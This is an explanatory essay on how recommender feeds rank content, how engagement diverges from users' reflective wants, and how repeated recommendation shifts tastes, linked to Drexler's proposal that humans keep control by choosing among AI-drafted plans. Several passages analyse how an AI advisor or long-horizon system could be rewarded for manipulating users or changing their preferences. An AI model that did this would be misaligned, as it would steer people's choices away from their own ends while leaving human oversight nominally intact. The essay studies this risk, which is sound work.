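# Recommender systems and users' ends: how choosing from a machine-ranked menu can serve the system's objective

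## How recommender systems work and why they bear on choosing among AI proposals

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the few items a user sees from a large stock. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, X, Instagram and TikTok, choose the next video on YouTube and the next song on Spotify, and pick the profiles Tinder shows its members. People and companies upload far more than anyone could look through, so something has to narrow the stock before a user can choose. The user then chooses freely from what is left. This arrangement now draws interest beyond social media because one proposal for keeping humans in charge of very capable AI systems would give people a similar role, choosing among plans that the systems draw up.

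### One evening's feed

Suppose Hanna, a nurse, opens a video app on the bus home. Before the first video appears, the app's software has already done most of the choosing. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on feeds and authenticity, divides this work into four stages, following a description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. First, in moderation, software removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the stock, which may run to millions of items, to about 500 that could plausibly interest Hanna. A ranking model scores each one by how engaging she is likely to find it, typically by adding up weighted predictions of several kinds of response. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, and may spread out one creator's videos if they hold all the top places. The result is the slate, the short list of items that Hanna sees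 at one time.

The predictions are based mostly on records of behaviour. In effect, the ranking model estimates how people similar to Hanna responded to videos similar to this one. The estimate uses her age, language, location and contacts, but her own past behaviour weighs most, according to Brown. Such behaviour is usually called engagement, and it includes clicks, likes, shares and viewing time, which the app can record without asking her anything.

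Hanna skips a comedy sketch, watches forty seconds of a man restoring an old axe, and lets a clip about hospital staffing run to the end, although it makes her angry. The app logs each response, along with what it had shown her and in which position. The next slate immediately draws on her updated history. Engineers also retrain the model on logs from many sessions, so tonight's responses adjust the predictions behind next week's slates. Her responses to those slates then become data for later retraining.

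The log records Hanna's responses only to videos the app showed her, so it has no data on how she would respond to the millions it left out. If candidate generation dropped a Portuguese course she would have loved, the log has no response from her to that course that could lead retraining to bring it back. Engineers can reduce the problem by including some items at random, though this usually lowers engagement.

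### What a free choice from a menu reveals

A preference is what a person is disposed to choose at a given moment. On the bus, Hanna preferred the staffing clip. An end is something a person wants for its own sake and endorses on reflection. Hanna wants to be close to her husband's family, who speak Portuguese, and she would still want this if she thought about it for a week.

Brown uses a related distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt between first-order desires, which people have without reflecting on them, and second-order desires, which concern what they want to want. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to be one every day, but she does not endorse that desire, and she really wants to paint. Anyone who had only her attendance record, which is similar to a feed's log, would conclude that she loved the law.

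A system's objective is the quantity its developers built or trained it to increase. In a feed, the objective usually combines predicted engagement with deductions, for instance for probable clickbait or fake accounts. Brown, following Thorburn and colleagues, stresses that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. The company picks the objective, and Hanna had no say in it, though it may suit her well enough.

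A person can choose freely from a menu and still serve the objective of whoever selected the options. For example, a works canteen offers four dishes each day, which the contractor who runs it picks from a repertoire of two hundred according to profit margin. A man whose doctor has told him to cut down on salt takes the lentil stew because he likes it best of the four. Nobody has pressured him or lied to him, and he could have left. But if the contractor had picked the dishes by salt content, the same man with the same tastes would have chosen just as freely and eaten a different lunch. His freedom applies only to the final step, so finding out whose objective the lunch served requires changing the rule for selecting the dishes, while keeping the man and his tastes the same, and seeing how his lunch changes.

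Unlike the canteen, a feed shows each user a separate menu, changes it many times in a sitting, and records what the user looks at.

A menu that someone else composed isn't necessarily bad. Hanna cannot search millions of videos herself, so the practical alternative to her feed is another menu made by someone else. Brown points out that people rely on recommendations for careers and partners as well as films, often with good reason, and are usually relieved to have them.

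### Training for the next response or for the long run

Reinforcement learning is a way of developing software by trial and error. The software takes an action in some situation, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its internal settings so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar situations. The main difficulty is that the reward may come long after the actions that led to it. If a chess program gives up its queen on move 20 and wins on move 35, the win has to be credited partly to the sacrifice, and much of the field's mathematics deals with spreading credit over earlier actions. When engineers apply the method to a feed, the situation is whatever the app has on record about Hanna, the action is a slate, and the reward is her engagement.

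They must then decide how far ahead to count. A myopic system is one whose training maximises only the response to its next recommendation. A long-horizon system is one whose training maximises the total response over many future recommendations. Write r₁ for Hanna's engagement with the next slate, r₂ for her engagement with the one after, and so on. A myopic system picks the slate with the highest expected r₁. A long-horizon system picks the slate with the highest expected value of

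r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later responses count. With γ at 0 the system is myopic again.

Suppose the app can show Hanna one of two clips this evening. A stand-alone sketch would keep her watching for four minutes and leave her habits unchanged. The first episode of a serial would keep her watching for three minutes, but it would also bring her back for two extra minutes on each of the next ten evenings. The myopic system shows the sketch. With γ close to 1, the long-horizon system shows the serial, which scores about 23 minutes against the sketch's four. The serial's score is the same whether Hanna is glad she found it or wishes she had never started it.

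Both kinds of system can change what Hanna later likes, since anything she watches may do that, but only long-horizon training gives a slate credit for the change. The distinction is less clear in practice. A company may train two versions of a myopic ranker, run both on live users for three months, and keep the one that brought more people back. Its staff have then selected for long-run engagement, even though neither version's training counted anything after the next response.

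### Drexler's proposal that AI systems plan and people choose

K. Eric Drexler has long argued against the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he describes advanced AI as a growing range of services that perform bounded tasks, including planning. Here, a "planning assistant" means an AI system that proposes courses of action for a person to choose from.

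In section 27 of the report, Drexler asks whether competition will force people to hand their decisions to machines. He thinks it often will for tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading at high speed, because machines are faster. He thinks strategic decisions are different because they leave time to think, the stakes are higher, and the criteria may be ambiguous. People can use the machines' competence here and still make the decision themselves, because a system good enough to decide well is also good enough to draw up a strong list of options.

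The options would differ in their mix of benefits, drawbacks and risks. Drexler proposes that developers judge them by Pareto criteria, which rule out a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so nobody has to write down a complete formula for what people want. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he gave the example of a military leader who asks to see plans with different trade-offs between the effect on opposing forces, the danger to civilians and the reaction abroad. He said such leaders would not want to give up their power or have a system guess what they want.

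In Section 27, Drexler forecasts only that senior decision makers will keep their authority. He does not try to show that whoever picks from the menu thereby keeps control of the ends, which would require a premise about how the menu was made. He even allows for a leader under time pressure who might "scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick, gut choice", a situation close to Hanna's on the bus.

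Drexler had addressed the missing premise in section 25, on advice. Suppose that a client follows a plan with probability p, and that the plan is worth v if she follows it and nothing if she does not. An advisor optimised for results then scores p × v. If v is 10 and clients follow the plan half the time, the score is 5. If the advisor plays down the risks and p rises to 0.9, the score rises to 9, so optimising for results rewards manipulation. Drexler's remedy is to optimise for results on the condition that the client accepts the advice. The score is then v, which stays at 10 however the advisor describes the plan, so playing down the risks gains nothing. By contrast, a feed that ranked purely by predicted clicks would score items on p alone.

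The argument seems right, but much depends on how developers measure v. If they ask clients a month later how satisfied they are, an advisor could still score higher by making its clients easier to satisfy. Conditioning on acceptance protects the client's choice but doesn't address what happens to the client afterwards.

Drexler also doubts that the market will favor candid advisors. Where success depends on demand, he writes, "the most popular systems may optimize advice for seduction rather than value", and he compares the result to news that spreads regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. Later, in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) says that developers select AI systems for being useful and pleasing to humans. He gives engagement-driven feeds as an example of systems that do what people selected them to do and still cause harm, but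 he offers no data there on the harm.

Drexler's later versions of the proposal put more emphasis on using many systems in different roles. In his essay on the open agency model, several models propose plans and independent critics help to compare them. He notes that people already use AI this way for tasks like travel planning. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his recent essays, humans choose among the plans, and other AI systems advise them on problems and trade-offs. Feedback from the results is then used to revise "both means and ends", so Drexler does not expect people's ends to stay fixed.

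Rival planners and critics address the canteen problem, because a critic can point out options missing from the menu. They address it less well if the critics also stay in use by pleasing the same client. Competition among them would then push the whole menu towards what appeals to that client, which is the pressure Drexler describes in the market for advice.

### Routes by which ends could pass to the system

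A person might choose freely every time and still end up pursuing what the system's objective favors. This could happen in three ways, which people who write about feeds often fail to distinguish.

In selective service, a recommender serves some of the wants a person already has and neglects others. Hanna wants distraction, news about her hospital and some progress in Portuguese, and a feed that ranks items by viewing time will serve whichever of these keeps her watching. Her wants have not changed, but one gets an hour a day and another gets nothing. A planning assistant could do the same to someone who asks for career advice by offering five plans that all raise income, because earlier users tended to pick such plans. Selective service can occur without any change in tastes, so to establish it a researcher has to compare what people get with what they would choose from a wider stock or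 would endorse on reflection.

A user's preferences can also change without anyone planning it. After some months of restoration videos, Hanna may come to care about hand tools. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person is disposed to choose, whatever its cause. A myopic system can cause such a shift, and retraining can then amplify it by filling her slates with more chisel videos, even though training never rewarded the system for changing her. Showing that the feed caused the shift requires knowing how her tastes would have developed under a different feed.

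It is also the hardest of the three to judge. Brown describes a mother who asks her son, who wants to become an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. If he gives up the plan, her question has changed what he wants, probably for the better. Brown thinks feeds can also prompt people to question who they are in useful ways, provided that users can control them and see why an item appeared. Some shifts in preference also leave a person's ends unchanged. Hanna may click on more chisels and still want, when she thinks about it, what she wanted before.

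The remaining possibility is that the objective rewards changing the user. An influence incentive exists whenever a system would score higher by changing the user, and long-horizon training creates one wherever some slates make people easier to retain the next month. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has emphasized this possibility. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever raised the score. But the incentive leads to the behaviour only if training comes across slates that change people in ways that raise the score, and the logged data contains enough signal to identify them. Establishing that this has happened requires showing that the system picks its slates because of the change they produce, not just that users changed.

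Each claim is thus stronger than the one before it. A feed that shows users angry posts may not make them angrier, and even if it does, its training may never have rewarded a slate for that effect. The remedies also differ. A settings page where Hanna could ask for more Portuguese would help with selective service, but it would help much less with rewarded change, because the feed might already have shaped what she asks for.

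## How ranking by engagement departs from what users want

In the ranking stage, Hanna's app sorts its candidate videos by score. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) call the formula that produces the score the value model. They based their account on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents because the companies keep the details private.

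### Adding up predicted responses

Machine learning supplies one part of the formula, namely the probability that this user will like, comment on or share this item, and the time she will probably spend on it. Engineers train the models behind these estimates only to predict accurately. The other part is a set of weights that fix how much each kind of response counts. Staff usually choose the weights, with the help of live tests, user surveys and their own judgment. In the simplified version that Brown reprints, with illustrative weights, the score is

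1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

where P stands for a probability. The first four terms are engagement. The last three are the penalties that, as Thorburn and colleagues note, keep real platforms from ranking on engagement alone.

Suppose the recommender can put one of two videos at the top of Hanna's slate, an angry clip about hospital staffing or a short Portuguese lesson. The numbers below are invented, and viewing time is in minutes.

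| | Weight | Staffing clip | Portuguese lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a comment | 3 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a share | 10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Expected viewing time | 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a fake account | −6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Chance of low-quality news | −7 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chance of clickbait | −10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **2.78** | **2.46** |

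The staffing clip ranks first, even though the penalties take 1.76 points off its score and Hanna is three times as likely to press "like" on the lesson. If asked which video she would rather have watched, she would pick the lesson. If the staff lowered the weight on viewing time from 4 to 3, the lesson would come first, by 1.96 to 1.88, with Hanna's tastes and the two videos unchanged. Better prediction wouldn't change the order, because the example already assumes that every probability in the table is exactly right.

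The penalties don't solve the problem either. They apply to material the company has decided is bad, and an honest, well-made clip can incur none of them and still be one Hanna wishes she had skipped.

Companies set the weights differently. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube leans towards watch time and that Facebook adjusts the weights for each user. Some companies let software choose the weights to raise a single overriding metric, such as the share of users who keep coming back. A weight can be negative, such as the one on the chance that a user will ask to see fewer similar posts. The weights need regular revision because, when a "like" button is made bigger, people press it more often and each press is weaker evidence of what they value. After Facebook changed its weights in 2018 to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned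 the company that the change was helping divisive material spread.

### When longer sessions leave the user worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem would exist even without advertising, which gives companies a reason to keep people on their platforms longer. They imagine a company that cares only about its users' welfare but has to infer that welfare from what users do. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, while the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

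Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective one that thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. They treat the reflective self's wants as the person's real ones, much as Brown does with Frankfurt's second-order desires.

Each clip Hanna watches has a probability p of hooking her impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, her reflective self decides. That self gets an average value v from each clip while it stays interested, but after every clip there is a probability of 1 − q that it loses interest, after which clips are worth nothing to it. For each clip she watches, she also gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness and q its span.

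So a session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each clip in it leaves her better off by v − W. The unwanted part starts when her reflective self has had enough and ends at the first clip that fails to hook her. It lasts p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

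average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, her reflective self leaves the app closed, and both are zero.

If v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, Hanna watches five clips on average and her welfare is 10. Engineers test two changes to the feed. One adds clips that hold her considered interest for longer, which raises q to 8/9. The other adds clips that end on a cliffhanger, which raises p to 0.8. Each lengthens the average session to nine clips. But the first raises her welfare to 18, while the second lowers it to 6, because she still wants only five clips and sits through four more.

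If the engineers keep going in the second direction, session length keeps rising. At p = 0.9 it reaches 14 clips, and her welfare is down to 1. Session length peaks at about p = 0.91, where her welfare reaches zero and she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

They also prove a general condition for when the two goals conflict. Suppose that, among all the content a company could show, the selection that maximises session length gives users strictly lower welfare than the selection that maximises welfare. Then the first selection is either more moreish than the second, or has a longer span and a lower value per item. The latter can occur even when users have no weakness of will. If a ten-part tutorial replaces a short video that would have taught the same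 thing, q might rise from 0.8 to 0.9 while v falls from 3 to 1.5. With p still at 0, sessions double to ten clips and welfare halves to 5.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, since clips that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too. Suppose v = 3 + p, with q at 0.8 and W at 1 as before. As p increases, welfare rises to a peak of about 11.5, when p is around 0.55 and Hanna watches six clips, and then falls. Session length peaks at nearly 20 clips, when p is around 0.94, and by then there is no welfare left. A company that raised p step by step from zero to that level would first help her and then harm her, but would see session length rise throughout.

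Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is close to the best thing a company can do if none of its content strongly tempts people to keep consuming it and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

Hanna's tastes never change in this model. The system harms her only by serving her impulsive self at the expense of her reflective one, so this is a case of selective service rather than preference shift.

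### Why the logs cannot tell the two cases apart

The company in the model observes only session lengths, and a full record of them is no more useful than their average. A session's length is the sum of two waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping the two values doesn't change the distribution of session lengths. With v = 3 and W = 1, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.6 produces sessions averaging 6.5 clips and a user welfare of 8.5. Swapping q and p leaves the average and spread of session lengths the same but reduces the user's welfare to 1.

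Real companies record much more than this, but recording more clicks does not automatically help a model learn what users want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out that large volumes of behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions. A model trained on such data therefore learns mostly about users' impulses.

A user who understood the problem could try to send a clearer signal by refusing some of what the system offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) works out how much effort this would take. In its example, someone wants calm music while working, on a service that plays one track after another until the listener breaks off. If catchy music keeps him listening for ten tracks and calm music for five, and he always goes along with whatever comes on, the service does better by playing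 catchy music. To make calm music the better choice for the service, he has to refuse the catchy sessions more than half the time until the software learns.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest instead surveying users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the company should help people stop. It could also ask users how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they actually spend. In the model, the difference is p/(1 − p), the unwanted part of the session. These surveys can be small because they are meant to show how far the company can trust its engagement data.

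### What Twitter users said about their own timelines

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American users of Twitter (now X) this kind of question about tweets from their own feeds (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited participants through a site that pays people to take part in studies. Many took part more than once, giving 1,730 sets of answers. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological timeline would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which timeline each came from. One of the questions about each tweet was whether they wanted to be shown tweets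 like it.

This design controls for the accounts people chose to follow. Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but that could be because people follow angry accounts.

Twitter's ranking picked tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological timeline, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Standard deviations here measure the spread between users in the chronological timeline. The picked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17.

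Users had mixed views on whether they wanted these tweets. Across all tweets, they rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06, but they rated it 0.18 lower for political tweets, where it also selected the most anger. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline, which they had not planned in advance, based on users' stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's selection.

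However, the stated-preference timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Milli and colleagues contrast this preference for one's own side with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced favoritism towards people of the user's own race or religion. Unlike that favoritism, political loyalty may be something people still endorse when they stop to think.

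The effect may have been exaggerated by the small pool of tweets, which held only about twenty, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking for engagement. A reader who would have welcomed a civil post from a political opponent may not have had one to choose. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without partisan hostility instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

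The audit also captured each timeline only at single moments, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Past recommendations had influenced even the chronological baseline. It drew on the accounts people followed, and people tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them.

### How much use people would rather avoid

People can answer a survey without having to act on what they say. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people would act on it, in a study of about 2,000 American adults (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). The participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

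A randomly chosen part of the sample could use the app to set a daily limit for each of these. A new limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override it once they reached it. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78 percent set limits strict enough to stop them at times and kept using them through the final weeks of the experiment. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, or 16 percent. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. This is hard to explain if people merely liked to say that they wanted to spend less time.

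The researchers offered another randomly chosen part of the sample $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Use today therefore raises the demand for use tomorrow. This preference shift is in how much people want to scroll, not in what they like to see. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out such habits.

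To estimate the total effect, Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results. The model implies that without self-control problems, people would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, a 31 percent reduction. This is larger than the 22 minutes because overuse on one day strengthens the habit that leads to overuse the next. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade.

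Participants varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. The participants were volunteers, although weighting the sample to resemble the American population makes the estimate larger. The surveys also helped people choose limits that matched their own ideal, and according to the brief, a tool without this help would probably have had less effect. Short videos have spread widely since 2020, and the experiment cannot show their effect.

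The experiment also did not vary how any feed ranked its items. People may lose time to a chronological feed or a web browser too, so the 31 percent measures unwanted use of these apps, not the part that ranking by engagement added. People can also benefit greatly from an app they overuse. The 2026 brief puts the total loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for American users, but cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. Similarly, in the earlier example with the cliffhangers, Hanna lost four units of welfare to the change but was still six units better off than without the app.

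### Whether to believe clicks or statements

Someone who trusts clicks can object that all this takes people's statements too seriously. Hanna may say in a survey that she wants Portuguese lessons because she would like to be the sort of person who takes them. If the app filled her slate with lessons, she might close the app after two minutes. On this view, her evening's viewing shows what she wants better than her survey answer, which reflects what she would like others, or herself, to believe about her.

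The companies' experience gives this some support. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) notes that users whose feeds are ranked by engagement consistently return more over the long run than users with unranked feeds, and that companies value engagement mainly because it brings people back. Coming back next month is a more considered choice than clicking on the next clip. But in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user returns whenever a visit leaves her even slightly better off than staying away. A company could therefore tell from retention that a feed had become worse than nothing, but not whether Hanna was getting the version that gives her 18 or the one that gives her 6.

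People may still give flattering answers about what they want, and researchers have tried to design studies that reduce this problem. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To lower the pressure to look good, the researchers asked them to put together a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. The resulting feeds drew on more reliable sources than a feed built to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. The study can't show how common the gap is, because it left out the four people who showed none. Using an invented person may also have affected the results, since people may choose more responsibly for someone else than they would want anyone to choose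 for them.

A better test is whether what people say beforehand matches how they feel afterwards. It may not, since psychologists have found that people often misjudge what they will enjoy. In one experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people predicted their own reaction to an event better from a stranger's report than from information about the event. Recommender systems work in much the same way, using other people's reactions to predict a user's own.

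Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared the two kinds of forecast on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In 2023 and 2024, the site asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The site's predictions reached 0.34, and stronger recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings reached 0.54 to 0.59. Adding the member's forecast to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the average squared prediction error by 26 percent.

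The recommenders did better when the task was to rank one member's films. Trained recommenders ordered pairs of films correctly 64 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for members, a difference small enough to be chance. For old films with many ratings, the recommenders did at least as well as members.

These results count against the idea that stated preferences are only aspirations. People know things about their own taste that their record doesn't show, perhaps that they disliked a trailer or that a trusted friend loved the film. But the later rating is also self-reported, so a member who thinks he ought to like a serious three-hour drama might predict four stars and then give it four even if it bored him. The 277 members who gave the ratings had also answered a question that almost everybody ignored, so they may know their own taste unusually well.

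What people say they want also depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an AI system interviewed users about the feed they wanted and raised details and borderline cases they had not thought of. Afterwards, 48 percent preferred the feed built from the interview, 29 percent preferred the alternative, and the rest were neutral. The advantage was greatest for people whose first description had left out their more unusual wishes. Their first answers were sincere but incomplete, rather than aspirational, and further questions can fill the gaps.

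Neither what people click nor what they say can simply be taken as what they want, since answering a survey may involve hardly more reflection than tapping on a video. The evidence is strongest when people give something up to act on what they say, as when participants in Allcott and colleagues' study locked themselves out of their own apps. For the 42 percent who were content with their phone use, the difference between what they click and what they want may be small.

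Even a company that trusted users' statements entirely over their clicks would have few statements to use. MovieLens put its question to members about 3 million times, and 98.8 percent of the prompts went unanswered. For nearly all the items a feed ranks, engagement is the only evidence available, so in practice a company has to decide how to use a few answers to correct what it infers from a very large number of clicks.

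## How repeated recommendation changes tastes without aiming to

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, what Hanna watches does not change what she likes. In real life, three months of restoration videos might make her fonder of them, or sick of them. A myopic system, trained only on her next response, does not account for this, but it can still change her taste a lot. Each evening it shows her what she is most likely to watch, watching it changes her taste a little, and the next evening's ranking reflects that change.

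### A rule for how viewing changes taste

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, put this process into a formula, which they took from work by Hązła and colleagues on how opinions polarize. A user's taste in round t is a list of numbers, pₜ, with one number for each feature a video can have. The video she watches in that round is a list of the same features, qₜ. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives pₜ·qₜ, her affinity for the video, or how much she likes it. After she has watched it, her taste becomes

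pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η (pₜ·qₜ) qₜ, rescaled to length 1

where η is a positive number that sets how impressionable she is. Rescaling to length 1 means dividing every number in the list by the same amount, so that their squares add up to 1. If she likes the video, her taste moves towards it, and the more she likes it, the further her taste moves. If she dislikes it, her taste moves away.

Suppose there are only two features, crafts and languages, and Hanna's taste starts at (0.8, 0.6). The app has two videos, an axe restoration at (1, 0) and a Portuguese lesson at (0, 1), so her affinity is 0.8 for the axe video and 0.6 for the lesson. A myopic system shows her the axe video. With η at 0.5, her taste moves to (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8, 0.6), or (1.2, 0.6). The length of this list is the square root of 1.44 + 0.36, about 1.34, and dividing by it gives (0.89, 0.45). The axe video now leads by more than before,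 so the system shows it again.

| Rounds watched | Affinity for the axe video | Affinity for the Portuguese lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

In every round, the system simply picked the video Hanna liked better at that moment. The company's records would show her liking its recommendations more each time, as if the system were getting better at predicting her tastes, when only her tastes had changed.

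Now suppose a glitch puts the lesson first on the opening evening. Her taste moves to (0.66, 0.75), the lesson now ranks first, and the myopic system keeps showing lessons. After five rounds she is at (0.17, 0.98). The same woman with the same system ends up with nearly opposite tastes, and in both cases she is very happy with the recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern prove more generally that if a system keeps repeating any video the user likes at all, her total rating falls short of the maximum by no more than a fixed amount, however long the process runs. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a system has identified what someone liked to begin with.

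Alternating the two videos would have kept her taste roughly where it was. The axe video multiplies the crafts number by 1.5, the lesson then does the same for languages, and after each pair she is back at (0.8, 0.6). A myopic system wouldn't alternate them, because after the first axe video the lesson has an affinity of only 0.45. Dean and Morgenstern show how to choose videos at random, with probabilities that balance their effects, so that a user's taste stays close to its starting point. Their method needs a stock with suitable videos on different sides of the user's taste, and users who become less impressionable over time.

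Personalization also affects how tastes differ between people. In the work by Hązła and colleagues, everyone sees the same content and the population splits into two opposed camps. If each user instead gets the video closest to her own taste, users' tastes cluster around the available videos, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". With ten videos, a million users would end up with ten tastes.

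All this depends on a rule that Dean and Morgenstern assume and do not estimate from real users. In the example, Hanna's interest in Portuguese fell because the rule rescales her interests so that one can grow only if another shrinks, not because anything she saw put her off the language. A real person might become interested in axes without losing interest in languages.

### Self-reinforcing interest and boredom

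Tastes can run to extremes even when interests don't compete. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user as having a separate level of interest in each item. Her interest in an item rises when she clicks on it and falls when she sees it but doesn't click. The paper calls the process degenerate if her interests move arbitrarily far from where they began.

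Suppose a click raises Hanna's interest in a kind of video by 0.1 and a skip lowers it by 0.1. If she clicks on axe videos 60 percent of the time, her interest in them grows by 0.02 per showing on average. At 80 percent, it grows by 0.06. As her interest grows, she clicks more often, so it grows faster. If she clicks on another kind of video only 30 percent of the time, her interest in it falls by 0.04 per showing on average, and she clicks on it less and less.

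Better prediction speeds this up. A recommender that predicts a user's interests exactly, and always shows the items she is most likely to click, shows her only what she already likes best. Jiang and colleagues find that such a system degenerates fastest. A recommender that picks items at random spreads its recommendations over the whole pool, so her interests change slowly. The main remedy Jiang and colleagues propose is to keep adding new items to the pool.

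Jiang and colleagues also distinguish two effects that people often confuse: filter bubbles, in which the system narrows what it shows, and echo chambers, in which exposure strengthens the user's tastes. A filter bubble can form while those tastes stay the same. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper on Facebook's research site, gives an example of both effects at once. A system that learns from a user's responses to objectionable videos may come to show him mostly those, and he may begin to look for them and like them.

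Boredom has the opposite effect. Suppose that watching a kind of video lowers Hanna's interest in it by 0.3, and that the interest recovers by the next round if she watches something else. She starts again at 0.8 for crafts and 0.6 for languages. The myopic system shows the axe video, and her interest in crafts drops to 0.5, so it shows the language lesson next. Her interest in languages then drops to 0.3 while her interest in crafts recovers to 0.8. The system keeps alternating, although nobody designed it to offer variety. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations. Both effects may hold for the same person, who tires of axe videos over an evening but grows fonder of them over several months.

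### The diversity paradox

Studies of people's actual consumption disagree about whether recommenders narrow it. Some found that people on Spotify listened to less varied music. Others found a "diversity paradox", in which each person's choices became more varied while the population concentrated on fewer items. This can happen if a recommender introduces everyone to the same few unfamiliar items.

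Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used simulations to look for an explanation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They trained eight kinds of recommender on the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site, and then simulated two further years of choices. For each choice, a simulated user either picked from the recommender's list of 20 items or chose without it. The researchers varied how often users picked from the list, from never to always, and retrained the recommenders every month on the choices made so far.

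The researchers measured how unevenly each user spread her consumption over the items she had tried. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread theirs more evenly. On Amazon the difference was small and depended on the recommender. But at any fixed level of reliance, users' consumption became steadily more uneven from month to month. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion created by looking only at the end.

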